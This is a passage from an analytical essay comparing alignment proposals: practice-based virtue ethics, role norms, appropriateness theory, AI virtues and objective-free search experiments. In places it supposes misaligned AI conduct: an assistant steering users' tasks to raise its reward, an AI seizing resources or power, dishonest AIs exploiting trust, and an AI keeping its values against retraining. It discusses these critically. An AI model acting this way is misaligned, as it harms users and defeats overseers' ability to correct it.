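| Truth | $0$ | $1-\varepsilon$ |

Ines does best by reporting honestly if she wants credit, since the answer she publishes will win either way, but she does best by lying if she wants the truth to win. Bright calls this a noble lie and notes that the temptation is greatest for influential scientists, who have the most reason to think they can sway their field. The makers of scientific atlases are a historical precedent, as they drew idealised specimens because they feared that readers would mistake the quirks of a real one for typical features.

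Grietzer claims more than Bright does. According to Grietzer, Bright demonstrates that a community of scientists devoted to maximising truth would predictably turn to fraud and to other means such as propaganda, threats and bribery. Bright's model includes only false reporting, and it shows when truth-seekers would have a reason to lie, but not how often they would have one. In the model, truth-seekers who fully trust their own results never have such a reason. The comparison is also awkward for admirers of MacIntyre, because credit, an external good, would keep Ines honest.

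Still, Bright's diagnosis supports the filter. Ines goes wrong by putting her own view of the truth ahead of what Bright calls a "communal duty of honest reporting". If all her colleagues did the same, readers could no longer learn from published papers what anyone had found.

Both writers allow an exception that matters for AI. Bright says that noble lies might even do good if scientists were very reliable judges of which results are misleading. Grietzer grants that the filter may not deter a "god-like optimizer" that could simulate the future of whole civilisations. So the practical argument for the filter weakens as an AI's foresight improves. Grietzer also argues that the standards of good science are partly defined as the ones that honest attempts at good science lead to. On that view, imposing an outcome by force is not a faster way to get better science. But this argument will only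 persuade an AI that already cares about doing science well.

### Copies of Greek philosophy

Grietzer argues that a total such as the overall excellence of philosophy quickly loses its meaning outside the practice. This is a reply to the idea that a maximiser could account for all this by assigning a number to that total and respecting the filter because doing so usually increases it.

Suppose that Aristotle's work is the greatest achievement in philosophy so far. Should the maximiser fill the universe with separate civilisations, each designed to reproduce classical Greek philosophy? If that seems absurd, the maximiser needs a reason not to do it. It could give disproportionately more weight to longer traditions, discount traditions that resemble each other, or value Aristotle's work mostly for what it led to. Grietzer thinks that any choice between these would be arbitrary, and that philosophers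 never have to make it. When they decide what to write next, they at most need to compare the paths their own tradition might take.

Grietzer calls this a "type mismatch". People's values guide them from inside activities already under way, while a maximiser needs a ranking of whole possible worlds. If Grietzer is right, human values may be quite robust, and objectives like the hospital's fail because they force those values into the wrong form. Their failure is then not evidence that the values are fragile or arbitrary.

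The argument explains why philosophers can ignore the question about copies, but it doesn't show that everyone can. A government with a limited budget has to choose between philosophy and physics, and an AI able to found new civilisations would have to decide whether to do so, since doing nothing would also be a decision. Love of philosophy won't settle either choice. Grietzer accepts that somebody has to divide resources between practices, and treats this as part of the central problem of alignment.

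### Helping from outside

No practice can meet all its own needs. Mathematicians need offices, injured athletes need surgeons and some couples need a therapist. Grietzer uses the term "support practice" for an activity that serves another practice from outside. A support practice has its own standards, including respect for the independence of the people it serves. Good couples' therapists, for example, are closely involved in a relationship without taking it over. Because teaching serves other practices, MacIntyre thought it was only a set of skills, whereas Grietzer would see that service as a reason to study what good support requires.

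Grietzer thinks alignment theory should fundamentally be about support practices, since people mostly want AI to help them with their own lives and work. But an AI could serve those people well while being terrible for everyone else. Grietzer imagines a therapist AI that skillfully treats a couple on Mars and strips the Earth for computing power to treat them even better.

To rule this out, Grietzer treats the virtues as adverbial practices, which are ways of doing anything at all, such as kindly, honestly or respectfully. Honest people want themselves and others to be more honest in the future, but they won't lie to bring that about. An AI that practised transparency would likewise try to stay transparent and become more so, but would refuse to deceive anyone now to increase transparency later. Grietzer proposes a decision rule that gives much more weight to acting well now than to acting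 well in the future.

Kindness also has to meet a material efficacy condition. Grietzer claims that people can almost always find an action that is very kind and also does a lot to spread kindness, not that the kindest action always does the most to spread it. This is plausible in a family or a good workplace, but less so among people who exploit kindness. There is no equivalent of Tao's case study for kindness, although Grietzer's argument depends more on kindness than on mathematics. Mathematics has a subject matter that limits what counts as doing it, even if the limits are unclear. Kindness has no subject matter to limit it in this way, yet the argument relies on it to restrain the therapist on Mars.

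### Does good work promote good work?

Even in mathematics the evidence is thin. Tao calls the idea a conjecture and supports it with one story, chosen because it turned out so well. Testing the idea would also mean looking at admired work that led nowhere. Tao's essay contains a possible example, Saharon Shelah's proof of van der Waerden's theorem, an older result about progressions. Tao calls the proof "brilliantly creative" but adds that nobody has yet integrated its ideas into the rest of the subject, though Tao expected that to happen eventually. Anyone can say the same of any admired work that has had no successors so far, which makes the conjecture hard to refute.

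The story of Szemerédi's theorem also supports a weaker claim than Grietzer needs. It shows that excellent work led to more excellent work, but the material efficacy condition requires excellent work to be roughly the best mathematical way of producing more of it. There are everyday exceptions to that. A mathematician who spends a year correcting a shared database of results may do more for the future of the subject than one who proves a beautiful theorem, though few colleagues would call the corrections excellent mathematics. An agent that cared about the future of mathematics would then have some reason to do less excellent work. In this case the departure is harmless, and even admirable, but it shows that doing good work and promoting it match less closely than the formula suggests.

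The match may also depend on how people have had to work until now. Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the goals of mathematics, such as solving problems, developing theories and training the next generation, have usually advanced together. People who spent years on a hard problem would invent techniques and teach them to students along the way. Tao warns that the goals can stop advancing together when people pursue one or two of them too hard, and that AI is particularly likely to have this effect. For example, a machine can supply a correct proof without anyone teaching students along the way.

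Grietzer could answer that a proof nobody learns from isn't excellent, because it fails condition C. But a critic could then object that the theory is true by definition, since excellent work would promote excellent work only because anything that doesn't isn't called excellent. A reader of *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, an earlier forum post that makes much of the same argument, raised this objection and called the idea "meaningless, or tautological". The reply was that only some qualities reliably promote themselves, so the requirement excludes others.

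The reply works because condition D ties excellence to qualities that people can judge without knowing what the work will lead to. A field can have plenty of elegant proofs and still lead to nothing further. But the reply makes the material efficacy condition a factual claim, which needs checking separately for each practice. Medicine fits the condition less well than mathematics does. A doctor who cures an ordinary infection has done excellent work even if nobody learns anything from it and it contributes nothing to later medicine. Medicine may make more sense as a support practice for the rest of people's lives.

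### More than one standard

Several different standards might meet the condition in the same field, a possibility Grietzer mentions in a footnote but doesn't pursue. Tao observes that schools of mathematics attract like-minded people, who disagree with other schools about which qualities matter most. One school might prize solving problems and another building theories, and each might keep producing work that is excellent by its own standard. This variety is probably healthy among human mathematicians, as Tao thinks, because the schools challenge one another. But developers who wanted to train an AI to do excellent mathematics would have to choose whose judgement to train it on, and they couldn't use the condition to make that choice.

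Bad standards can also promote themselves, as Grietzer concedes of some forms of "anti-excellence". Suppose a group of researchers favour one another's papers and hire one another's students. The more they succeed, the more papers of their kind appear, and the more referees like such papers. Condition D should catch the worst cases, since the group's work will eventually lack most of the qualities that outsiders can recognise, but that could take a generation.

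A practice can even satisfy everything in Grietzer's account and still be harmful. Writing computer viruses seems to be an example, since a clever virus builds on earlier ones and inspires others, and virus writers can recognise elegance and originality in each other's code. Mathematics carries a milder version of this risk. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a course that taught students that pursuing beauty can lead mathematicians to produce harmful work, because their ideas of good mathematics are often disconnected from ethics. The material efficacy condition at best identifies practices that can sustain themselves, so Grietzer has to rely on kindness, honesty and the other adverbial practices to keep them decent.

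### Is it natural for a machine?

Grietzer's last major claim is that eudaimonic rationality is a natural form of agency for AIs as well as for people. "Natural" here means roughly that it is stable, easy to learn, likely to evolve in different kinds of mind and a feasible target for machine learning.

The argument is that people and AIs both tend to repeat what has worked. Someone who succeeds in spreading honesty gets better at the means they used, whether that was being honest or lying. Grietzer gives the example of a government that sets up a secret police force to kill the enemies of democracy, and gives it more money whenever it convincingly reports finding one. The force then has an incentive to keep finding enemies, and may end up distorting the government that created it. A government that promotes democracy democratically doesn't create such an institution.

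Selection can also work against virtue. A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues*, a forum post that proposes aligning AI to virtues, argues that an AI committed to playing fair would struggle to beat one that does whatever it takes. Grietzer's secret police example shows that ruthless methods have hidden drawbacks, but not that these usually outweigh the gains. Whether they do probably depends on how well others can detect cheating and how much they punish it.

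Some readers of Grietzer's essay doubted that its argument carries over from humans to machines. One asked what the nature of a machine is. If it is to optimise, then "promote x x-ingly" becomes "optimise optimisation optimally", which rules nothing out. If machines have some other kind of excellence, Grietzer would need to say what it is and why it should resemble human virtue. The same reader found it inconsistent to warn against steering practices from outside and then impose human practices on machines.

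The charge of inconsistency isn't very damaging, because every beginner gets their first standards from someone else, including MacIntyre's child at the chessboard. The question about the nature of machines is harder. The habits that a particular system picks up in training are what matter, so Grietzer doesn't have to find an essence that all machines share. Language models learn from human writing, much of it by people engaged in practices, and this may help them recognise good work, though a system can do that without caring about the work.

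Grietzer lists conditions that a training process would have to meet, but reports no experiments. *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* is more cautious. It leaves open whether ordinary reinforcement would produce values of the right shape, and says such values may depend on some special feature of human minds or of the human world. Young mathematicians, for instance, spend years among colleagues whose respect they want and who can tell when their work is bad, and nobody knows how much of that an AI would need.

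## The case for social roles, norms and virtues

An AI that practised mathematics or medicine as Grietzer describes would have to care about the work itself. Other critics of giving AI a single objective want an AI that does its job properly, behaves as its community expects or has a good character. These qualities may be easier to train, and none of them requires the AI to love any particular activity.

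### The good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach. According to this approach, preferences represent people's values well enough, rational agents maximise preference satisfaction, and an aligned AI does the same for one person or many.

Their basic objection is that a preference is only a ranking. Someone may choose one film over another because it is funnier or because a friend worked on it, and the ranking is the same either way. People construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, health and beauty. A system that learns only the rankings will have trouble predicting what the person would think of something new. Expected utility theory doesn't supply those reasons and values, because it covers how to satisfy preferences, not which ones deserve to be satisfied.

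Preferences also change. When they change because the user has learned something, an AI could aim at what a better-informed user would want. But people also take up an art so that they will come to appreciate it, or get used to bad conditions and stop wanting better ones. Neither change simply makes them better informed, so an AI that serves preferences has no obvious way to decide between the old preferences and the new ones.

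One might try giving the AI a different reward for each task. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and $c_t$ the task the user has set. An assistant that cares about its total reward maximises

$$U=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(s_t,c_t)$$

and can raise the total by influencing the tasks. If it scores more for formatting a report than for checking the figures, it has a reason to talk the user out of having them checked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant that compares two histories only if the same tasks come at the same times in both. Between histories with different tasks it would have a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. It would then try to do each task well without trying to change which tasks it got. They add that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

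One proposal is to align an AI with the standards of its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which includes admitting that it may not know what the user wants. If the user is deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich country without political freedom, a good assistant helps them think and doesn't pretend that one option is clearly better. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating the user, and it won't help them hurt other people.

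Developers already do something like this when they train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, as they often do. They call those choices preferences, but they typically ask the raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater who privately enjoys a rude answer can still mark it down as a bad answer for an assistant to give. The best argument for the role view seems to me to be that it makes better sense of the data developers already collect. However, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes, the data doesn't change after developers collect it, so the finished model works from a "static snapshot" while its users and the world keep changing.

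### Who sets the standards of a role

One way to settle what an AI should do for many people is to add up their preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to support this. Suppose that every person and the AI satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that they all share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

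$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's preferences are complete enough for the theorem to apply. Comparing one person's gain with another's loss also takes a moral argument that utility theory doesn't provide. A central planner couldn't realistically compute the best outcome for all of humanity, and whoever built one would hold immense power. A simple vote can also go wrong. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders have a claim that isn't reflected in the vote count, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider giving them a veto.

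Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by each kind of AI negotiate its standards, ideally accepting only those that none of them could reasonably reject. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where negotiation fails or takes too many resources, the AI could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to.

Hypothetical agreement is convenient, but someone has to work out what people would agree to. Two developers could reach opposite conclusions about what patients and doctors would accept, and there would be no actual negotiation to settle the matter. Their conclusions would then depend largely on their own idea of a reasonable patient.

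### Completing the pattern

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also doubt that people share a hidden set of values for AI to discover. They argue that people who disagree deeply can live together because a shared sense of appropriate behaviour prevents and settles many conflicts. Appropriate behaviour depends on the setting, so a comedy-writing assistant may make jokes that would be inappropriate from a customer-service bot.

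Their model of how people decide what to do has no utility function in it. It starts from three questions that the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen proposed: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The model treats the mind as containing something like a large language model, which answers the questions by continuing a pattern. If $o$ is what a person observes, $z$ what they currently have in mind and $p$ their predictive model, they draw an action $a$ from

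$$a\sim p(\,\cdot\mid o,z)$$

Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. She will most likely eat the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she may be more likely to eat the banana. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden would have the same effect here, but it would also affect what she does around apples elsewhere. Her liking for apples is one part of the context that shapes what she does, and it doesn't automatically override the other parts.

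Norms enter through approval and disapproval, which Leibo and colleagues call sanctions. Let $m$ be Alice's memories, and $m'$ the same memories with disapproval added after someone performed action $a$. If she is sensitive to sanctions, then

$$p(a\mid o,m')<p(a\mid o,m)$$

Gossip about someone else can take the place of scolding Alice herself. They define a norm as a behaviour that people across a society, including strangers, encourage through a conventional pattern of sanctions. Norms can be explicit, such as laws, or implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People follow implicit norms without being able to state the rule.

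*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) extends this to reasoning. It argues that being rational means meeting a community's standards of justification, which is why some disciplines prefer logical argument and others narrative. It also claims to be simpler than rational-choice theory, because the modeller doesn't have to specify anyone's payoffs. I doubt it is much simpler, because a language model trained on a culture's writing has already absorbed most of the customs the theory is supposed to explain.

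Much of this draws on the American pragmatist philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt" rather than getting a clearer view of some deep truth. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing … quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues accordingly reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They are also pragmatists about their own theory, and defend the language model in the head as a useful way of talking, not as a discovery about what people really are.

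They recommend giving AI systems more information about their setting, letting communities customise them, having them learn continually from approval and disapproval, and dividing authority between users, developers, platforms and regulators. They deny that every norm is acceptable. For example, they would defend the widespread condemnation of war crimes as part of what allows different groups to coexist.

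The theory suits today's language models better than much of the older alignment theory does. In 2016, AI safety researchers used the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone, and it was hard to see how to write a reward function for that. A language model already knows that the phone probably belongs to someone. Leibo and colleagues say that when such a system fails, it looks like an actor who has forgotten which part to play. But an AI that knows what people expect may still not do it, and one that understands the norms very well could use them to win trust it doesn't deserve.

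Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriate behaviour can be bad. They cite research finding that women volunteer for thankless tasks at work more often than men do, and are asked to more often. Many societies once considered slavery appropriate.

### Character

In *Aligning to Virtues*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that an AI devoted to certain outcomes has an incentive to gain power so that it can bring them about. This puts it in conflict with people who want other outcomes, and with people who share its aims but disagree about the means or don't trust it. An AI bound by fixed rules is safer but rigid, since an action that is harmless when one AI takes it may do great damage when a million do. People would also fight over who sets the rules, and over access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which would let them train the rules out. An obedient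 AI will help its user harm others, which gives people a reason to fight for control of it.

Ngo wouldn't want to be governed by any of these kinds of politicians, and would prefer ones with integrity, honour, kindness and a sense of duty. Perhaps AIs should have such virtues too. Grietzer's adverbial practices are closely related to this idea, but Ngo's argument relies more on how virtues would work in a world of many AIs.

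Someone who follows a rule against lying can still mislead people, whereas an honest person tries to make sure that others understand. Virtues also let an AI use what it knows about its situation, such as whether an instruction has gone to one copy or to thousands. Honest AIs could trust one another. Ngo hopes that a virtuous AI would keep its values when people tried to retrain it for harm, so that companies might safely let others modify it. But an AI with a slightly mistaken idea of kindness would presumably also keep that idea when its developers tried to correct it.

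Ngo accepts that virtues leave an AI more room for judgement, which makes it harder to tell whether the training has worked. But Ngo expects more agreement about virtues, since people who disagree about whether a politician does good often agree about which virtues the politician has.

Several commenters reply that people agree mainly on the words for virtues. They ask whom the AI should be kind to and what it owes a duty to, and one points out that some ideas of honour lead to killings. Another worries that an agent can easily redescribe a harmful act as a virtuous one. It could call an attack justice because the opponent broke a promise, or call domination benevolence because the people being dominated seem to lack the right virtues. These are good objections, because an AI would most need the agreement in hard cases. But they apply to "harm" and "welfare" too, so they don't show that virtues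 are worse than the alternatives, only that Ngo has overestimated one of their advantages.

A different criticism concerns competence. One commenter asks who would want the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American air safety, run by an AI that was unshakeably honest and fair but didn't think hard about consequences, when what matters is whether planes crash. Another commenter answers that a powerful AI whose objective was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes, along with everyone able to build one. Both examples are caricatures. A regulator who neglected crashes wouldn't count as conscientious. Still, good character can't replace knowledge of what makes aircraft safe, which a regulator has to learn from aviation.

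Ruthless AIs might beat virtuous ones, which is also a problem for Grietzer's argument. Ngo's scheme could overcome this problem if honest AIs gain enough by working together, but they must be able to recognise one another. A commenter suggests that this may require interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, to advance far enough to verify that a system is honest. Until then, a dishonest AI could benefit from trust and cheat when doing so was to its advantage. Another commenter adds that even rich and powerful people now respect social norms partly because they depend on other people, and that advanced AI could remove this dependence. That is also a problem for the theory of appropriateness, since disapproval has less effect on those who need nobody's help.

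It also matters who chooses the virtues. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to actively support human flourishing, including the cultivation of virtues, rather than merely avoid harm. They warn that this could become paternalistic, with a system nudging people towards somebody else's idea of a good life, so they propose letting users and communities choose the guiding ideals. This works fairly well for an adult who wants help becoming more patient, but it is harder to apply in a hospital, where the surgeon, the patient and the management may each choose different ideals.

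### A treatment that everyone expects

Suppose the surgeons at a hospital have always kept patients in bed for two weeks after a certain operation. Good trials have since found that the rest doesn't help recovery and causes more blood clots. The hospital's written protocol still requires it, patients expect it and nurses plan their shifts around it. A surgeon orders it for a patient, Mr Osei, and the order needs approval from the hospital's AI.

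On the role view, what the AI should do depends on its job. An AI whose job is to check orders against the protocol should approve this one, while a reviewer of medical soundness should query it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't have to defend the protocol, since they accept that social norms can be oppressive and want AI to adapt as norms evolve. They could say that patients who knew about the trials would never have agreed to the protocol. But the AI would then be replacing what people did agree to with what they would agree to if they knew more medicine, and to do that it must already have judged that the treatment is bad.

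Under the theory of appropriateness, the AI asks what a reviewer at this hospital does with an order like this, and the answer is that the reviewer signs it. Every past approval supports that answer, and nobody has ever got into trouble for approving bed rest. Remembering the trials might change the prediction, as remembering Bob's request did for Alice. However, Leibo and colleagues think that implicit norms usually override explicit ones when people act in private. Bed rest is an implicit norm at this hospital, a matter of habit, while "follow the evidence" is closer to a saying, so reviewers will often follow the habit. Although this probably describes many hospitals well, it is a poor way to instruct an AI.

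The surgeons may not even believe in bed rest. Leibo and colleagues describe how people who dislike a custom can all keep quiet because they fear the consequences of dissent. If each surgeon privately doubts bed rest but orders it anyway, an AI that learns from their orders will learn a custom that none of them supports. The AI could also strengthen the custom. Leibo and colleagues say one person can't change a norm alone, but they cite an experiment in which a minority of about a quarter changed the whole group's norm. A single AI model that reviewed orders in a quarter of a country's hospitals might have similar influence, and by approving bed rest in all of them it would give each hospital another reason to think the treatment was normal.

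An AI with Ngo's virtues would at least tell the surgeon about the trials, and would not let Mr Osei think the evidence favoured two weeks in bed. Beyond that, the virtues give less guidance, because the AI might have a duty to its employer or to the patient, and refusing to approve the order could be brave or arrogant. An equally honest AI that had never heard of the trials would approve the order in good faith.

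On the practice view, the order is bad medicine by medicine's own standards, even if the department is used to such orders. MacIntyre says a beginner has to accept the best standards achieved so far, which may not be those of the beginner's colleagues. The AI should therefore query the order and cite the trials, and it might suggest that the hospital compare its own patients' results. If it followed Grietzer, it wouldn't quietly alter the order or exaggerate the danger to get its way, because those aren't proper ways to improve medicine. It should also listen to the surgeon, who may know something about Mr Osei that makes the trials a poor guide to his case.

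### Mistaken by its own standards

A well-designed reviewer based on any of these views could send the surgeon the same query. The views differ more sharply over what makes the custom a mistake.

The theory of appropriateness can account for the surgeons' mistake if their habits conflict with something else they accept. For Leibo and colleagues, one claim justifies another for a group if the group's norms of reasoning allow it. They also accept that a community's norms can serve its goals well or badly. Forecasters, for example, have found that certain techniques improve their accuracy. So if the surgeons accept trials as evidence and want their patients to recover, they are wrong about bed rest by their own standards.

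Now suppose that the department gradually loses interest in trials and comes to trust the experience of its senior surgeons, who remember many patients doing well after bed rest. The department's new standards of evidence then justify the custom. Leibo and colleagues can still point to other communities that would object, such as regulators, researchers and patients' groups, which is a good reason for wanting to divide authority, as they do. But they resist the further claim that the old standard of evidence was better from an objective "view from nowhere".

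A defender of practices would say that the department has become worse at medicine, even if everyone in it is satisfied. A follower of Rorty could reply that this is only the verdict of other doctors. But Leibo and colleagues mention that people encourage skilled woodworking in one another and also reproduce it because of physical criteria such as stability. Medicine has physical criteria too. Whether Mr Osei's blood clots does not depend on what his surgeons approve of, so a critic can point to something besides another community's opinion.

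Some practices lack such a check. MacIntyre's claim that medieval painters had only part of the idea of portraiture depends on what later painters made and later viewers learned to see. If European painting had stopped at icons, no physical evidence, such as a blood clot, would have shown anyone what was missing.

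## The case for search without objectives, and what the experiments show

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that when computers search for solutions, measuring progress towards an ambitious goal can be a poor way to reach it, because the steps that lead there often don't resemble it. Similarly, a patron in 1300 who paid painters for better icons would have had no reason to pay for the changes that eventually led to Rembrandt.

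*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around people's fingers when they pull. To get out, they have to push their fingers together, which seems to trap them further. Anyone who judged each movement by how close it brought their fingers to getting out would keep pulling.

Lehman and Stanley use the term "stepping stones" for the intermediate steps that a search needs. They call a problem deceptive when a reasonable measure of progress leads the search into dead ends. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the measure becomes less informative as the objective becomes more ambitious. The concern here is that a search may never achieve its objective, even when the objective is well chosen. This differs from the hospital example, where the AI went wrong by achieving a badly chosen objective.

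### Rewarding what is new

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes new candidates by copying the best ones with random changes. The score normally measures how close a candidate comes to the goal. In their alternative, novelty search, the score measures how much a candidate's behaviour differs from behaviour the search has already found. In one experiment, each candidate was a small neural network that steered a simulated robot through a maze, and the search worked like this:

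1. Each network steers a robot for a fixed time, and the program records where the robot ends up.
2. The program works out the average distance from that place to the $k$ nearest places where other robots have ended up. This is the network's novelty score.
3. If the score is high enough, the place goes into a permanent archive, so later robots get little credit for ending up there again.
4. The networks with the highest scores become the parents of the next ones. The random changes can add new parts to a network, so more complicated behaviour becomes possible over time.

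In symbols, the novelty of a final position $x$ is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest of the other positions. Suppose $k$ is 2 and robots have so far stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres scores 0.5 and one that stops at 9 metres scores 6.5, whether or not the exit is in that direction.

The harder of the two mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and the search had to explore places with much lower scores before it could find a way through. When the score was based on the robot's final distance from the goal, the algorithm produced a successful robot in 3 of 40 runs. Choosing the parents at random worked about as well, with 4 of 40. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, after an average of 35,109 trials.

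Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot. Its robots walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those from a search that rewarded distance. At first, novelty search rewarded robots just for falling over in a new way. Once it had found the simple ways of falling, a robot had to stay on its feet for a while to do anything new.

These results depended on limits on what a robot could do. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, and the search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2. Robots could now end up somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes.

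The maze experiment is good evidence against one way of pursuing a goal, but not against having one. Lehman and Stanley counted a run as a success if a robot reached the goal, so someone who cares only about reaching it has reason to consider novelty search. They reach much the same conclusion: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them."

Lehman and Stanley also warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better, since it has no tendency to refine a solution once it has found one. Novelty is itself a fixed score, which depends on what the designers count as behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

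### A skull that nobody was looking for

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008, let people breed pictures. A small network generated each picture by computing the brightness of every point from its position. Users picked the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the site made a new set by randomly changing the networks behind the chosen pictures. Users could also continue breeding pictures others had published, as Secretan, Beato and colleagues explain in *Picbreeder*. Over seven years, more than 1,000 users produced almost 10,000 pictures, according to Stanley in *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

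One of the pictures was a skull. It appeared after 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The users who chose those ancestors liked them for their own sake and weren't trying to make a skull.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to recreate six Picbreeder images by making them targets. They kept the algorithm and the type of network, but replaced users' choices with a score for how closely each image matched the target. They did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation instead of 15.

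| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The runs that succeeded on the two simplest images still produced networks with two to four times as much structure as the originals. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the search worse, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and would score even lower.

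The comparison is less fair than it seems. Someone who deals five cards and then tries to deal the same five again will probably fail for a very long time, but that doesn't make it a mistake to want particular cards. Picbreeder's users might have been just as pleased with an owl, so 74 generations is how long it took to find something interesting, not a skull in particular. Woolley and Stanley partly accept this. They say even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, and suggest judging Picbreeder by the whole range of images it produced.

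*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error, also works well for reaching these target images if researchers choose the network's layout in advance.

But the networks it produces are different inside. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the website for the same project, compares the effect of changing a single number in different skull networks. In the network that people bred, individual numbers control features such as the mouth opening or an eye winking. In the one trained by gradient descent, changing a number wrecks the skull. Training a network to reproduce a specific image can therefore succeed and still leave later users with less to build on.

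### Novelty that an observer can learn from

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. This excludes a screen of random dots, which is always new in some sense but which few people would call creative.

Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the item produced at time $T$, after seeing everything up to time $t$. The system is novel if

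$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that, for an observer who stops learning at time $t$, something harder to predict is always still to come. It is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that seeing more of the history always makes a later item easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. Viewers can learn how often each shade appears, and after that no later frame is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to new channels, each with its own arbitrary kind of static, the system fails the learnability condition instead. Every switch brings something new, but the earlier channels don't help viewers predict the next one.

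Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find each design new but could never learn the principles behind it. An alien with vast knowledge of engineering might understand every design and find none of them new. The system could be open-ended for a human student of engineering.

Mathematics fits the definition well, since students keep meeting results they couldn't have predicted, and what they learn helps them with the next ones. But the definition doesn't require the results to be good, so virus writers could satisfy it as easily as they satisfy Grietzer's account.

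It also requires the observer to fix the measure of error in advance, without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could call any system open-ended by ignoring what it produced. But people in a practice also change their minds about which errors matter. Listeners who come to appreciate Bartók's last quartets may get better at predicting the music, but they also start listening for different things.

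### Tasks that develop along with the learner

Hughes and colleagues' examples include two systems that keep giving learning agents new tasks. One of them, POET (2019), pairs each agent with its own terrain. As the agents learn, it creates new terrains through small random changes and looks for ones that some agents handle much better than others. It also occasionally moves agents between terrains. After billions of training steps, agents could cross terrains that were too hard for direct training to solve, using what they had learned on other terrains as a stepping stone.

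DeepMind published work on open-ended learning in 2021 and followed it in 2023 with AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The world allows 25 billion tasks, and the training favours those the agent can learn most from. As training went on, AdA could solve a wider range of unfamiliar tasks, either straight away or after a few attempts.

After about a month of training, though, the new abilities began to level off. Hughes and colleagues therefore count AdA as open-ended only over roughly that period. They attribute the plateau to limits in the range of tasks and the size of the agent's network. They expect POET to stop as well, once its agents can cross every terrain its description of terrains allows.

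The designers of both systems fixed the range of possible tasks before training began. Mathematicians can change their own range of tasks as they work, as Furstenberg did with his new approach to Szemerédi's theorem.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

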